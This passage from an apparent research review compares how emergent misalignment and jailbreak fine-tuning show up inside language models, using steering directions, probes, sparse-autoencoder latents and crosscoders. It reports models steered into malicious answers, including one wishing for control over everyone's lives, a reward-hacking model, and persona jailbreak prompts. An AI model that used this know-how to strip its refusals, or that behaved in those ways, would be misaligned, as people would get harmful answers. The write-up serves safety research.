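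Adding the resulting direction to the ordinary chat model made it misaligned. This worked at single layers from 12 to 31 and worked best near the middle, where up to half of the answers became misaligned. The chat model had received none of the harmful training, so it must already have been able to produce such answers when this direction was added.

For the ablation tests, Ed and Anna took directions from a smaller fine-tune on the same kind of medical data. Removing each layer's own direction reduced misalignment from 11.25% to 0%, and removing the layer-24 direction from every layer reduced it to 1%. They then removed the same layer-24 direction from another Qwen model, which they had fine-tuned with far more trainable weights on reckless advice about extreme sports. Misalignment fell from 20.2% to 4.5%, so the two fine-tunes evidently depended on something similar despite their different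 subjects.

However, one of their other experiments makes the picture less tidy. They trained a model with a single rank-1 adapter, the simplest form of LoRA, which adds

$$(a \cdot x)\, b$$

to the residual stream. Here $x$ is the input to the adapter, $a$ determines how strongly it responds, and $b$ is a fixed vector. This fine-tune amounts to a learned steering vector whose strength varies from token to token. It caused emergent misalignment, but the cosine between $b$ and the misalignment direction at the same layer was only 0.04.

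Ed and Anna found some evidence that the two vectors still share a relevant part. When they removed the misalignment direction from $b$, misalignment dropped by 30%. That direction has a cosine of 0.04 with $b$, so removing it shortens $b$ by less than 0.1%, and a tiny overlap seems to have had a large effect. They also found that the vectors' effects converge. The changes that steering with each vector caused in later activations had a cosine of 0.42, well above the value for random vectors.

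In another model, with nine such adapters, six seemed to produce general misalignment and two seemed to produce bad medical advice. Steering with the six made 52% of answers misaligned, none of them about medicine. Steering with the two "medical" adapters made 75% of answers misaligned, but only 7.7% of answers were medically misaligned, so the two roles were far from cleanly separated.

### Directions that don't transfer

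Li and colleagues applied the same method to datasets that differed in format as well as subject. They fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on these datasets, extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model, and compared directions only between models with the same starting model. The cosines below are averages over layers. "Odd tastes" means unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

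| Starting model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same medical content written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes written as code | −0.12 |

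The directions are similar when both datasets consist of ordinary conversation, as in the transfer from medicine to sports that Ed and Anna demonstrated. They are much less similar when one dataset is code. Rewriting the same bad medical advice as code lowered the cosine similarity to 0.46.

Li and colleagues then removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice. Its misalignment rose from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%. This seriously undermines the hope of using one direction as a universal repair, but the result comes from a single pair of datasets on one model, and they did not compare it with removing a random direction. The insecure-code direction may carry something about code or style that the medical model needed to behave normally.

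Some of the low cosines could also be due to noise, which would make two similar directions look different. Changing a dataset's format reduced the misalignment it caused by 52.5% on average, and a model that rarely misbehaves gives fewer bad answers from which to estimate a direction. Noise would less easily explain the rise in misalignment after ablation.

Li and colleagues propose instead that emergent misalignment spreads outwards from the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the starting model's activations. After fine-tuning, models gave more malicious answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice over 12 combinations of model and dataset. In a separate comparison on four models, the average correlation was only −0.08 when the starting model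 was instructed to act evil. On this view, a misalignment direction partly reflects the data that produced it and the questions used to extract it.

Two emergently misaligned models from the same starting model can give misalignment directions with a cosine near zero. A cosine near zero between the refusal direction and one of these directions would therefore not show that jailbreaking differs from emergent misalignment more than two cases of emergent misalignment differ from each other.

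### What probes detect

A direction can also be used as a probe, by checking whether an activation's projection onto it exceeds a threshold. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested this on four small models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, after fine-tuning each on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. In all four, a direction at the final layer separated "aligned" from "misaligned" activations with 99.6% accuracy.

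Syed ran the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same 115 non-coding prompts and recorded their activations at the last token of each prompt, before either model had answered. Syed then labelled every activation from the starting model "aligned" and every activation from the fine-tuned model "misaligned". The probe therefore identifies which model is running, but doesn't predict whether a particular answer will be bad.

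Any fine-tuning might leave a recognisable trace of that sort, so Syed also fine-tuned the Qwen model on secure code with the same settings. The probe's accuracy on this model was 50.0%, which is chance. This suggests that the probe responds to what the insecure code taught the model. But the control covers only one of the four families, and its reported effect size of exactly zero is surprisingly low, since even harmless training normally changes activations a little. A control model that had learned almost nothing would give the same result.

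The study also measures a behaviour narrower than misalignment. Syed counted how often a model put code, or references to insecure programming, in answers to questions unrelated to code. Qwen did this on 3% of prompts before fine-tuning and 66% afterwards. The increase is a side effect of the training, but a model that offers unwanted code is not necessarily malicious.

Subtracting the direction reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115, depending on the model. Random and perpendicular directions of the same length had almost no effect in three of the four families, while Gemma's result depended on which random direction Syed used. Directions he mapped from one family to another often reduced the unwanted code too, but random directions then worked about as well. A successful transfer between models may therefore show only that the receiving model is easy to disturb.

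Probes may also miss some kinds of misaligned model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that, on one artificial task, probes nearly always detected a model with an internal conflict about its hostile behaviour but almost never detected one trained to justify the same behaviour as helpful. It isn't known which of these an emergently misaligned model resembles more, and the answer could depend on the training data.

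None of these studies built a probe on one kind of fine-tuned model and tested it on the other. Tian and colleagues worked only with jailbroken models, and Syed used only insecure-code models. Syed included some jailbreak-style questions among 12 extra test prompts but again counted unwanted code, so the results don't show whether the models had become more willing to comply.

Transferring a probe between jailbroken and emergently misaligned models is also not straightforward. Tian and colleagues' probe distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones, but tests of emergent misalignment use only innocent questions, so the probe has nothing to detect, however badly the model behaves. Syed's probe could make the opposite error and label a jailbroken model "misaligned" simply because it has moved away from the starting model. The "toxic persona" latent, which can also be used to classify models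 as misaligned, is more promising because it at least has a meaning that researchers could check in both kinds of model.

### Reading a cosine between two directions

The obvious way to compare a refusal direction with a misalignment direction is to measure the cosine between them in the same model. Ed and Anna's post doesn't report this cosine. It connects the two subjects only by suggesting that the misaligned models' tendency to correct themselves may be related to refusal.

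If both failures came from losing one safety mechanism, the cosine between the refusal and misalignment directions should be clearly negative, because a jailbreak reduces activity along the refusal direction while emergent misalignment increases activity along the misalignment direction. Separate mechanisms would give a value near zero. Judging whether a cosine is near zero or clearly negative requires a baseline, and the usual baseline is poor.

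That baseline is chance. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen2.5-14B, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.014. By that standard, even Ed and Anna's cosine of 0.04 is almost three standard deviations from zero, though their two vectors are nearly orthogonal, and a cosine of 0.3 would look like overwhelming evidence of a connection.

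Real directions are not random, though. They come from averages over text, and text differs in length, tone and topic as well as in whatever the researcher cares about. Suppose a refusal direction is $a + c$ and a misalignment direction is $b + c$, where $a$ and $b$ are the parts that control the two behaviours and $c$ is an irrelevant difference in style. If the three parts are perpendicular and equally long, then

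$$\cos(a + c,\; b + c) = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{\lVert a + c \rVert \, \lVert b + c \rVert} = \frac{1}{2}$$

although the behaviours have nothing in common internally.

Noise can also produce a cosine of one half when both behaviours depend on one direction $s$, if each estimate includes its own independent error of the same length as $s$. So 0.5 could mean unrelated mechanisms with a common confounder, or one mechanism measured badly. Estimating each direction twice from separate samples shows how much noise there is, and Joad and colleagues did this for their refusal categories where they had enough prompts. Repeating the estimates wouldn't remove the confounder, which would appear in both samples, or the difference in method between a refusal direction taken from the end of the prompt and a misalignment direction averaged over the answer.

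Even a well-measured cosine doesn't reliably show whether two directions have similar effects. Joad and colleagues' refusal directions had typical cosines of only 0.4 to 0.6, but steering with them had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. Ed and Anna found that directions with higher cosines can have different effects. They built separate misalignment directions from answers about gender, medicine and money, which had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment direction, yet steering with the gender direction made all of the model's misaligned answers sexist.

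## Sparse-autoencoder comparisons before and after fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder avoids some of the difficulty of comparing refusal directions with misalignment directions. Researchers can apply one dictionary to the starting model and its fine-tuned versions, and see which latents became more or less active in each. They could then use the same latents to describe a jailbroken model and an emergently misaligned one. OpenAI has published this analysis in detail for emergent misalignment, but not for jailbreak fine-tuning.

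### How OpenAI found the latents

Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained a single SAE on the residual stream at GPT-4o's middle layer. They used the base model because they expected the concepts that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training. The SAE has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on any one token. They then applied it, unchanged, to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning.

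They ran both versions on the 44 questions of their misalignment test and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system message. The change score of latent $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \text{mean}(f_i \mid \text{fine-tuned model}) - \text{mean}(f_i \mid \text{starting model})$$

They calculated this score for nine misaligned models, eight fine-tuned on obviously incorrect advice and one on insecure code. They then ranked the latents by average score and took the top 1,000 as candidates. A latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest average increase.

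A high score shows only that fine-tuning made a latent more active. To find out which candidates affect behaviour, Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with each one at every token, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. They then retested the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and for each used the greatest strength that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent. Without such a limit, the comparison would favour latents that damage the model in general. Ten latents remained, and Wang and colleagues also steered the misaligned models away from each of them.

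Here is a small version with invented numbers, in which a researcher can afford to test only two candidates:

| Latent | Average before | Average after | Change score | Misaligned answers when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.10 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0% |
| A villain's speech | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 40% |
| Medicine | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | not tested |
| Practical advice | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 | not tested |

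The code latent's activation rose most, but steering shows that it has no effect on misalignment, so the researcher rules it out as a cause. The villain latent remains a candidate. The advice latent's activation changed more than the villain latent's, but the researcher never tests it because its activation fell. OpenAI later returned to latents whose activation had fallen.

### What the ten latents do

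Latent #10, the "toxic persona", had the most control over misalignment. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with this latent and offered the model one wish, the output was a wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment.

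Several of the other nine concern sarcasm. Latent #89 is most active on long passages of satirical bad advice, #31 on sarcastic reported speech, and #55 on sarcasm by fictional characters. Their decoder directions are more similar to one another than those of random latents, but the latents are not duplicates.

The latents also produce different kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with #31 could make it state falsehoods. Fine-tuning on obviously incorrect advice tended to raise #31 and #55, whereas fine-tuning on subtly incorrect advice tended to raise #249, which concerns understatement. Two emergently misaligned models can have rather different sets of active latents, so any comparison with jailbreak fine-tuning has to specify which one it uses.

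The rise in latent #10 was still enough to separate all of the misaligned models in the main comparison from all of the aligned ones, including models fine-tuned on correct advice. For the most relevant latents, activations on a single test question were enough. The result is less impressive because Wang and colleagues had ranked the latents using misaligned models from the same set, although they found that one misaligned model was enough to rank the most relevant latents at the top. The comparison didn't include a jailbreak fine-tune, so we don't know whether this method would group one with the aligned or the misaligned models.

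Latent #10 can also become more active without any visible misalignment. When only 5% of the code or health advice in the fine-tuning data was bad, the latent's activation increased substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. After Wang and colleagues repaired the insecure-code model by fine-tuning it on correct health advice, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned, but latent #10 was still more active than in the original model.

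This could matter for the jailbroken model that Betley and colleagues used as a control, which was trained on data that was 2% harmful. Its toxic persona latent might have risen a little without making its answers to innocent questions any worse. If so, it would share an internal change with the emergently misaligned model that no behavioural test had detected, and the importance of that change would be unclear.

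### Why fine-tuning raises these latents

Wang and colleagues tested whether activating latent #10 directly helps a model fit bad training data. They steered the original GPT-4o with the latent and measured its loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the training answers. The loss fell on every incorrect-advice dataset and rose on almost every correct-advice dataset. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice can therefore lower the loss immediately by raising the latent, even if nothing else in the model changes.

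The same test would be easy to run on a jailbreak dataset. If steering with latent #10 made compliant answers to harmful requests more probable, jailbreak fine-tuning might raise it for a similar reason. But a latent associated with villains may not help the model predict such answers, which are often polite and accurate and written in the style of an ordinary assistant.

Latents can also rise because of their position in activation space. Moving an activation a distance $\alpha$ along one latent's direction $d_i$ changes its projection onto another latent's direction $d_j$ by

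$$\alpha \,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

so training that strengthens one latent also tends to strengthen its neighbours. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) proposes this as the cause of emergent misalignment. Across Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss models, SAE latents linked to misalignment-inducing data lay closer to latents for harmful behaviour than latents from other data did. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic latents reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random.

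On this account, the same latent's activation could rise in a jailbroken model and an emergently misaligned one for different reasons, because each dataset might strengthen a different neighbour of that latent.

### The link to jailbreaks

The evidence linking latent #10 to jailbreaks comes from prompts. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 real-world jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless instructions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini judge which prompts described a transgressive persona in detail. The latent's peak activation distinguished these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreak prompts with an AUC of 0.93.

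The second figure is more informative. The latent responds less to prompts that ask for harmful information under the pretext of historical research. If it simply detected attempts to get around refusal, it would respond about equally to these prompts, so it seems to represent the kind of character the user has requested.

A jailbreak prompt and jailbreak fine-tuning may have few internal effects in common. The prompt describes an amoral character, and a latent associated with such characters could be active on that description even if the model then refused. After jailbreak fine-tuning, the model complies with a plain request that describes no character.

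Which latents change could depend on the training data. One dataset from Qi and colleagues demonstrated a persona that always accepts instructions, while other jailbreak datasets just pair harmful requests with compliant answers. The first seems more likely to change persona latents, though perhaps not the toxic one, since an obedient character need not be cruel.

Researchers comparing latent #10 before and after jailbreak fine-tuning would also need to run the original and jailbroken models on identical conversations. In ordinary chat data, the latent is highly active on jailbroken answers as well as on jailbreak prompts. If each model generated its own answers, the jailbroken model's answers would contain more toxic text, which could raise the latent's activation even if fine-tuning had not changed how the model represents that text.

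The closest available evidence on a model without refusals comes from the helpful-only GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both the safety-trained and helpful-only versions on human-written data, and latent #10, the toxic persona latent, was not very active in either set of fine-tuned models. Some of the helpful-only models still became more misaligned, giving more of the same narrow kinds of bad answers they gave before fine-tuning. This is some evidence that a model without refusal training can give more malicious answers without relying on the toxic persona latent.

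However, the measurement covers only the increase during the later fine-tuning. The latent could already have been more active in the helpful-only model than in the safety-trained one, and there seems to be no published comparison of the two. That comparison would be especially useful because the accounts imply different results. If refusal and persona are separate, latent #10 should be about equally active in both models on harmless questions.

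*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which uses a crosscoder instead of an ordinary SAE, reports a refusal-related latent among the changes in emergently misaligned models. This also hints at a connection between emergent misalignment and jailbreak fine-tuning.

### Latents that fall

Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning, so their first search could not find latents that fine-tuning had switched off. In a follow-up, OpenAI researchers used the same SAE to find the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most, then increased each one in the misaligned models to see whether good behaviour returned.

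The strongest latent was #-1, which also had the largest fall. Raising it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, while each of the other effective latents made the answers less coherent. It is most active on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's message, and slightly active on the word "ChatGPT" in the system prompt. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

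Lowering #-1 in the original model produced answers that GPT-5 described as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", which is far from malicious. This helps explain why many of the falling latents can repair misalignment but can cause little of it. Weakening the usual assistant behavior doesn't determine what replaces it, and in the emergently misaligned models the replacement comes from the toxic and sarcastic latents.

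OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt a new persona involves suppressing the default one. If so, jailbreak fine-tuning could lower #-1 when the data features an unusual character, but might not change it when the answers keep the assistant's usual helpful tone. Harmless fine-tuning on a different style, such as poetry, might lower it too. A fall in #-1 after both jailbreak and emergent-misalignment fine-tuning would therefore show only that both had moved the model away from its default persona.

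### Latents that matter without changing much

A second weakness of the first method is that it tests only latents with large changes, and these need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, select latents by their estimated effect on particular answers instead. For a latent with decoder direction $d_i$, the estimate at one token of the prompt is

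$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to $a$. The first bracket is negative if moving along $d_i$ would make the answer more likely. The second is positive if the activation already lies further along $d_i$ than usual. A latent gets a high score only if it could promote the answer and is active.

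In the invented example above, suppose the code latent's projection is 1.2 higher than usual, but moving along the latent's direction does not change the probability of a malicious answer. Its gradient term is then 0, so its attribution is $-(0)(1.2) = 0$. If the villain latent's projection is only 0.3 higher but its gradient term is −2, its attribution is $-(-2)(0.3) = 0.6$. Ranking by attribution therefore moves the villain latent ahead of the code latent, which had the higher change score.

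Dupre la Tour and Mossing then compare a misaligned answer with an aligned answer to the same prompt. The prompt activations are identical in the two cases, so only the gradients differ, and subtracting one attribution from the other gives

$$-\big((g_{\text{bad}} - g_{\text{good}}) \cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

They averaged this over tokens and over 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The 100 latents with the highest attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 whose activation had changed most. The average effect was also larger. The formula is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong when the gradient changes quickly along the direction, but steering provides a separate check.

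This method needs only one model, which makes it attractive for studying jailbreaks. A researcher could take harmful requests that a partly jailbroken model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and find the latents that favour compliance. They could then compare those with the latents for misaligned answers, without assuming that the important latents are the ones that changed most.

One result is a reason for caution in such a comparison. When Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to another model, which sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately, the same latent again had the highest attribution. This latent, which they call "provocative", is associated with dramatic, extreme political language. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

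Two quite different failures can therefore depend on the same latent, which makes it more plausible that jailbreaking and emergent misalignment share one. But this latent may simply make a model more extreme in whatever it is doing. In that case, its effect on both would be a less specific finding than a common safety mechanism.

### The same approach on open-weight models

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so replications on open-weight models are important. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (*BLOCK-EM*, 2026) followed a similar procedure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on incorrect financial advice. From the start, they considered both latents whose activation rose after fine-tuning and latents whose activation fell. They kept those that could induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one.

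They then fine-tuned the starting model again, penalizing any movement of these latents in the harmful direction. Penalizing latents found with the financial data also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad data. Averaged over six domains, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, while the models still learned most of the narrow bad behaviour. They replicated the full procedure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on a smaller Llama model. With prolonged training, however, misalignment could return, apparently because other latents or layers began to produce it.

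A partial replication of OpenAI's work fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and found latents similar to OpenAI's. In Llama, an "evil persona" latent was most active on prompts that ask the model to play an evil version of the DAN character, which resembles the link between latent #10 and persona jailbreaks. The Qwen latents included ones for cruelty, sarcasm and fictional villains. Setting ten selected latents to zero at a single layer considerably reduced misalignment in both models but did not eliminate it.

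The replication also included a model fine-tuned on good medical advice. Surprisingly, many of the misalignment-related latents became more active in that model too, although less than after bad advice. One tentative explanation is that the chat model strongly suppresses these latents and any fine-tuning weakens the suppression a little. If so, jailbreak fine-tuning might also increase their activity just because it is fine-tuning, and detecting this would require a comparison with a harmless fine-tune.

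### How far ordinary fine-tuning moves the latents

Harmless fine-tuning can change a great many latents even when the activations look almost the same. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the small chat model Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. Chopra compared the model with each fine-tuned version in two ways, using the cosine similarity between raw activations and the cosine similarity between lists of SAE latent activations. These are the results at layer 22 of 26, at the end of training:

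| Fine-tuning task | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The refusal task uses the WildJailbreak dataset but trains the model to refuse, so it is closer to the opposite of jailbreak fine-tuning. None of the four runs involves bad advice either. The tool-calling model was trained on only 50 examples, compared with 2,000 for each of the others, which may be why its latents changed least.

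The two measures can disagree this much because raw activations often have a large component in common. Suppose an activation changes from $(10, 1, 0)$ to $(10, 0, 1)$. The cosine similarity is 0.99 because the first number dominates both vectors. If the 10 is a constant offset, which an SAE subtracts before it computes latents, the remaining vectors are $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, and their cosine similarity is 0. An SAE also sets a latent to zero when it falls below a threshold, so a small drop across the threshold can switch the latent off.

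Chopra treats the divergence as a change in what the model represents, since the dictionary stays fixed. This is only partly convincing, because a dictionary trained on one model can describe another model's activations less well, and the poorer fit may turn some latents on or off. The cosine doesn't distinguish the effect of poorer fit from a change in what the model represents.

Two models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks could easily share many changed latents. Chopra found that fine-tuning Gemma changed latents about code even when the training data contained no code. At layer 22, four of the ten latents that switched on or off most readily in the sentence-relations model concerned code, as did five of 20 in the mathematics model. Altered code latents in a model trained on insecure code therefore might not result from the code in its training data.

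Chopra also concludes that safety training affects early layers unusually strongly, because it disturbed 30 latents at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the analysis selects ten latents for each direction of change that stands out from the rest, so the counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. This is much weaker evidence for the conclusion.

### What one dictionary can miss

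OpenAI's SAE covers only one layer, in the middle of the model, which seriously limits its use for studying refusal. On identical text, activations there depend only on the earlier layers. If jailbreak fine-tuning left the representation of harm intact and changed only how later layers use it, every latent would keep its old value, and the comparison would find no difference even if the model were thoroughly jailbroken.

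The dictionary was also trained before the fine-tuning, so it has no latent for an entirely new direction. Suppose it contains only the directions $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and fine-tuning changes an activation from $(2, 1, 0)$ to $(2, 1, 3)$. Both latents keep the same values, and the whole change goes into the reconstruction error. Wang and colleagues considered this a modest risk for their brief fine-tuning runs because they expected the model's representations to remain similar, but they suggested crosscoders for more extensive training.

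The search also depends on knowing which behaviour to look for. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead of their test questions, the toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100, but two of the final ten fell outside the top 1,000. When they used tests for deception and sabotage to study a model trained on reward hacking, they found two other important latents, one for deception and one for descriptions of crimes.

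Most of the 44 test questions are unlikely to prompt a refusal, so latents that detect harmful requests or trigger refusal should activate only weakly on them. Even if fine-tuning on bad advice had altered those latents considerably, their change scores could be close to zero, and they would then not be tested by steering. The absence of refusal latents from OpenAI's list of ten is therefore weak evidence that emergent misalignment does not affect refusal.

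## Crosscoders trained on both models at once

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from the activations of both models, so unlike OpenAI's dictionary, it can have latents for directions that fine-tuning created. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note they called preliminary. Much of the later work concerns ordinary chat training, but *Delta-Crosscoder* applies the method to emergently misaligned models. The refusal latent it reports is the closest thing to direct evidence that emergent-misalignment training also affects what jailbreak fine-tuning disables.

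### One code and two decoders

A researcher runs the same text through the starting model $S$ and the fine-tuned model $F$, and records both activations at the same layer and token. The crosscoder converts the pair into one list of latent strengths $f_i$, most of them zero. It then reconstructs each model's activation from that list, with a separate set of decoder directions for each model:

$$\hat{h}^S = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^S + b^S, \qquad \hat{h}^F = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^F + b^F$$

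Training reduces both reconstruction errors together while keeping few latents active. Since the two reconstructions use the same strengths, differences between the models have to appear in the decoders. The usual summary is the relative decoder norm, which Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, define as one decoder's share of the combined length. For the fine-tuned model it is

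$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^F \rVert}{\lVert d_i^S \rVert + \lVert d_i^F \rVert}$$

Here is an example with two-number activations, zero offsets and invented meanings:

| Latent | Strength | Decoder in starting model | Decoder in fine-tuned model | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 4 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Reckless advice | 1.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 |

The reconstructions are $(4, 0)$ for the starting model and $(4, 3)$ for the fine-tuned one. The medicine latent is shared, and the reckless-advice latent is specific to the fine-tuned model. A latent that only the starting model uses would have $R = 0$.

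The norm does not reflect changes of direction. A latent with decoders $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ also has $R = 0.5$, although fine-tuning has turned it by 90°. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, therefore also measured the angle between the two decoders. They compared six methods of training the same starting models on human preferences. On Llama and Qwen, one method mainly rotated shared features and another weakened the features related to preferences. Fine-tunes with a similar purpose can therefore change a model's internals in different ways, though none of the six was a jailbreak or a misalignment fine-tune.

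### Latents that only seem new

The original crosscoder keeps few latents active by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\mu \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^S \rVert + \lVert d_i^F \rVert \right)$$

where $\mu$ sets its strength. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this penalty can make a concept look new when the starting model already had it.

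They call one of the two artifacts complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.1 to the starting model's. With a latent strength of 1 and a squared reconstruction error (a simplification), the best decoder length $n$ for a contribution $c$ minimises

$$(c - n)^2 + \mu n$$

which gives $n = c - \mu/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\mu = 0.3$, the fine-tuned decoder has length 0.85 and the starting one has length 0. The latent gets $R = 1$, and the starting model's weak use of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

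The other artifact is latent decoupling. Two models that represent a concept identically need only one latent, with decoders $(d, d)$. The crosscoder could instead learn two latents, one with decoders $(d, 0)$ and one with $(0, d)$, both active whenever the concept is present. Both solutions give the same reconstructions and the same penalty, because the decoder norms sum to $\lVert d \rVert + \lVert d \rVert$ in each case. But the second solution appears to show that fine-tuning removed one concept and added another.

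To detect both artifacts, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly new latent and calculated how much of its fine-tuned decoder direction best fits the starting model's activations:

$$\beta^S = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\, d^F - h^S(x) \rVert^2$$

They calculated $\beta^F$ in the same way from the fine-tuned model's activations and took the ratio $\nu = \beta^S / \beta^F$. This ratio is near 0 if the concept is really new and near 1 if both models use it equally.

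To fix this, they replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text, up to a fixed average number per token. Training no longer penalizes decoder length directly, so there is less pressure to shrink a small decoder to zero. Decoupling also becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the limited number of active latents where one would do.

The table counts latents whose decoder vector for the starting model is at most a fifth as long as the one for the fine-tuned model. A latent is false if its $\nu$ exceeds 0.6. In the first two rows, the starting model is a raw text predictor and the fine-tuning is chat training.

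| Fine-tuning | Original: apparently new | Of these, false | BatchTopK: apparently new | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, more reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The original kind of crosscoder would therefore be a poor tool for comparing a jailbroken model with a misaligned one, because it could show many new latents in each model, most of them artifacts.

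Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents that BatchTopK ranks as most chat-specific affect behaviour. They added latents' contributions to the raw Gemma model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. Over the first few tokens of an answer, adding the most chat-specific half of 3,176 latents closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half and 78% for the whole dictionary. But over full answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part it captured. So even if a crosscoder's refusal latents show no change, fine-tuning may have changed refusal in ways the crosscoder didn't capture.

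Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the fine-tuned model now uses on different text, because both models share one set of strengths. If emergent misalignment strengthens characters that the model learned in pre-training, it is a change in how the model uses old concepts.

### Refusal latents from chat training

Several of the 134 latents in Gemma concern refusal. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb. Another is inactive on the bomb question but strongly active when a user says they dislike French people. A third is active on sensitive content in general, and a fourth becomes active after the model has refused.

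Steering shows that the latents influence different refusals. When Minder and colleagues added the harmful-instructions latent to a question about making cheese, the model replied that it could not provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. Adding the stereotype latent instead produced a warning about harmful generalisations, but needed five times the strength. Both times, the model still went on to discuss cheese-making.

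This agrees with Joad and colleagues' finding, from studying directions, that refusal has several parts with different triggers. It also suggests that, after jailbreak fine-tuning, a crosscoder might show shorter decoder vectors for some of these latents in the jailbroken model, and no change in others if the training data never included their triggers. In related work, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two unrelated models and found a latent in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

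### Why narrow fine-tuning is harder

The zeros in the table come from fine-tuning that is narrower than chat training. BatchTopK removes the false discoveries, but then no latent passes the threshold. The fine-tuned models still differ from their starting models, so the threshold or the training objective must be failing to capture the differences.

Part of the reason is that latents compete for a limited number of active slots. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, while a latent specific to one model reduces it by 1.0 in that model only. The shared latent is selected because its total is larger, even though the specific one reduces the loss more in its own model. When they selected active latents separately for each model, more latents looked new, but decoupling also increased and the number of truly specific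 latents did not.

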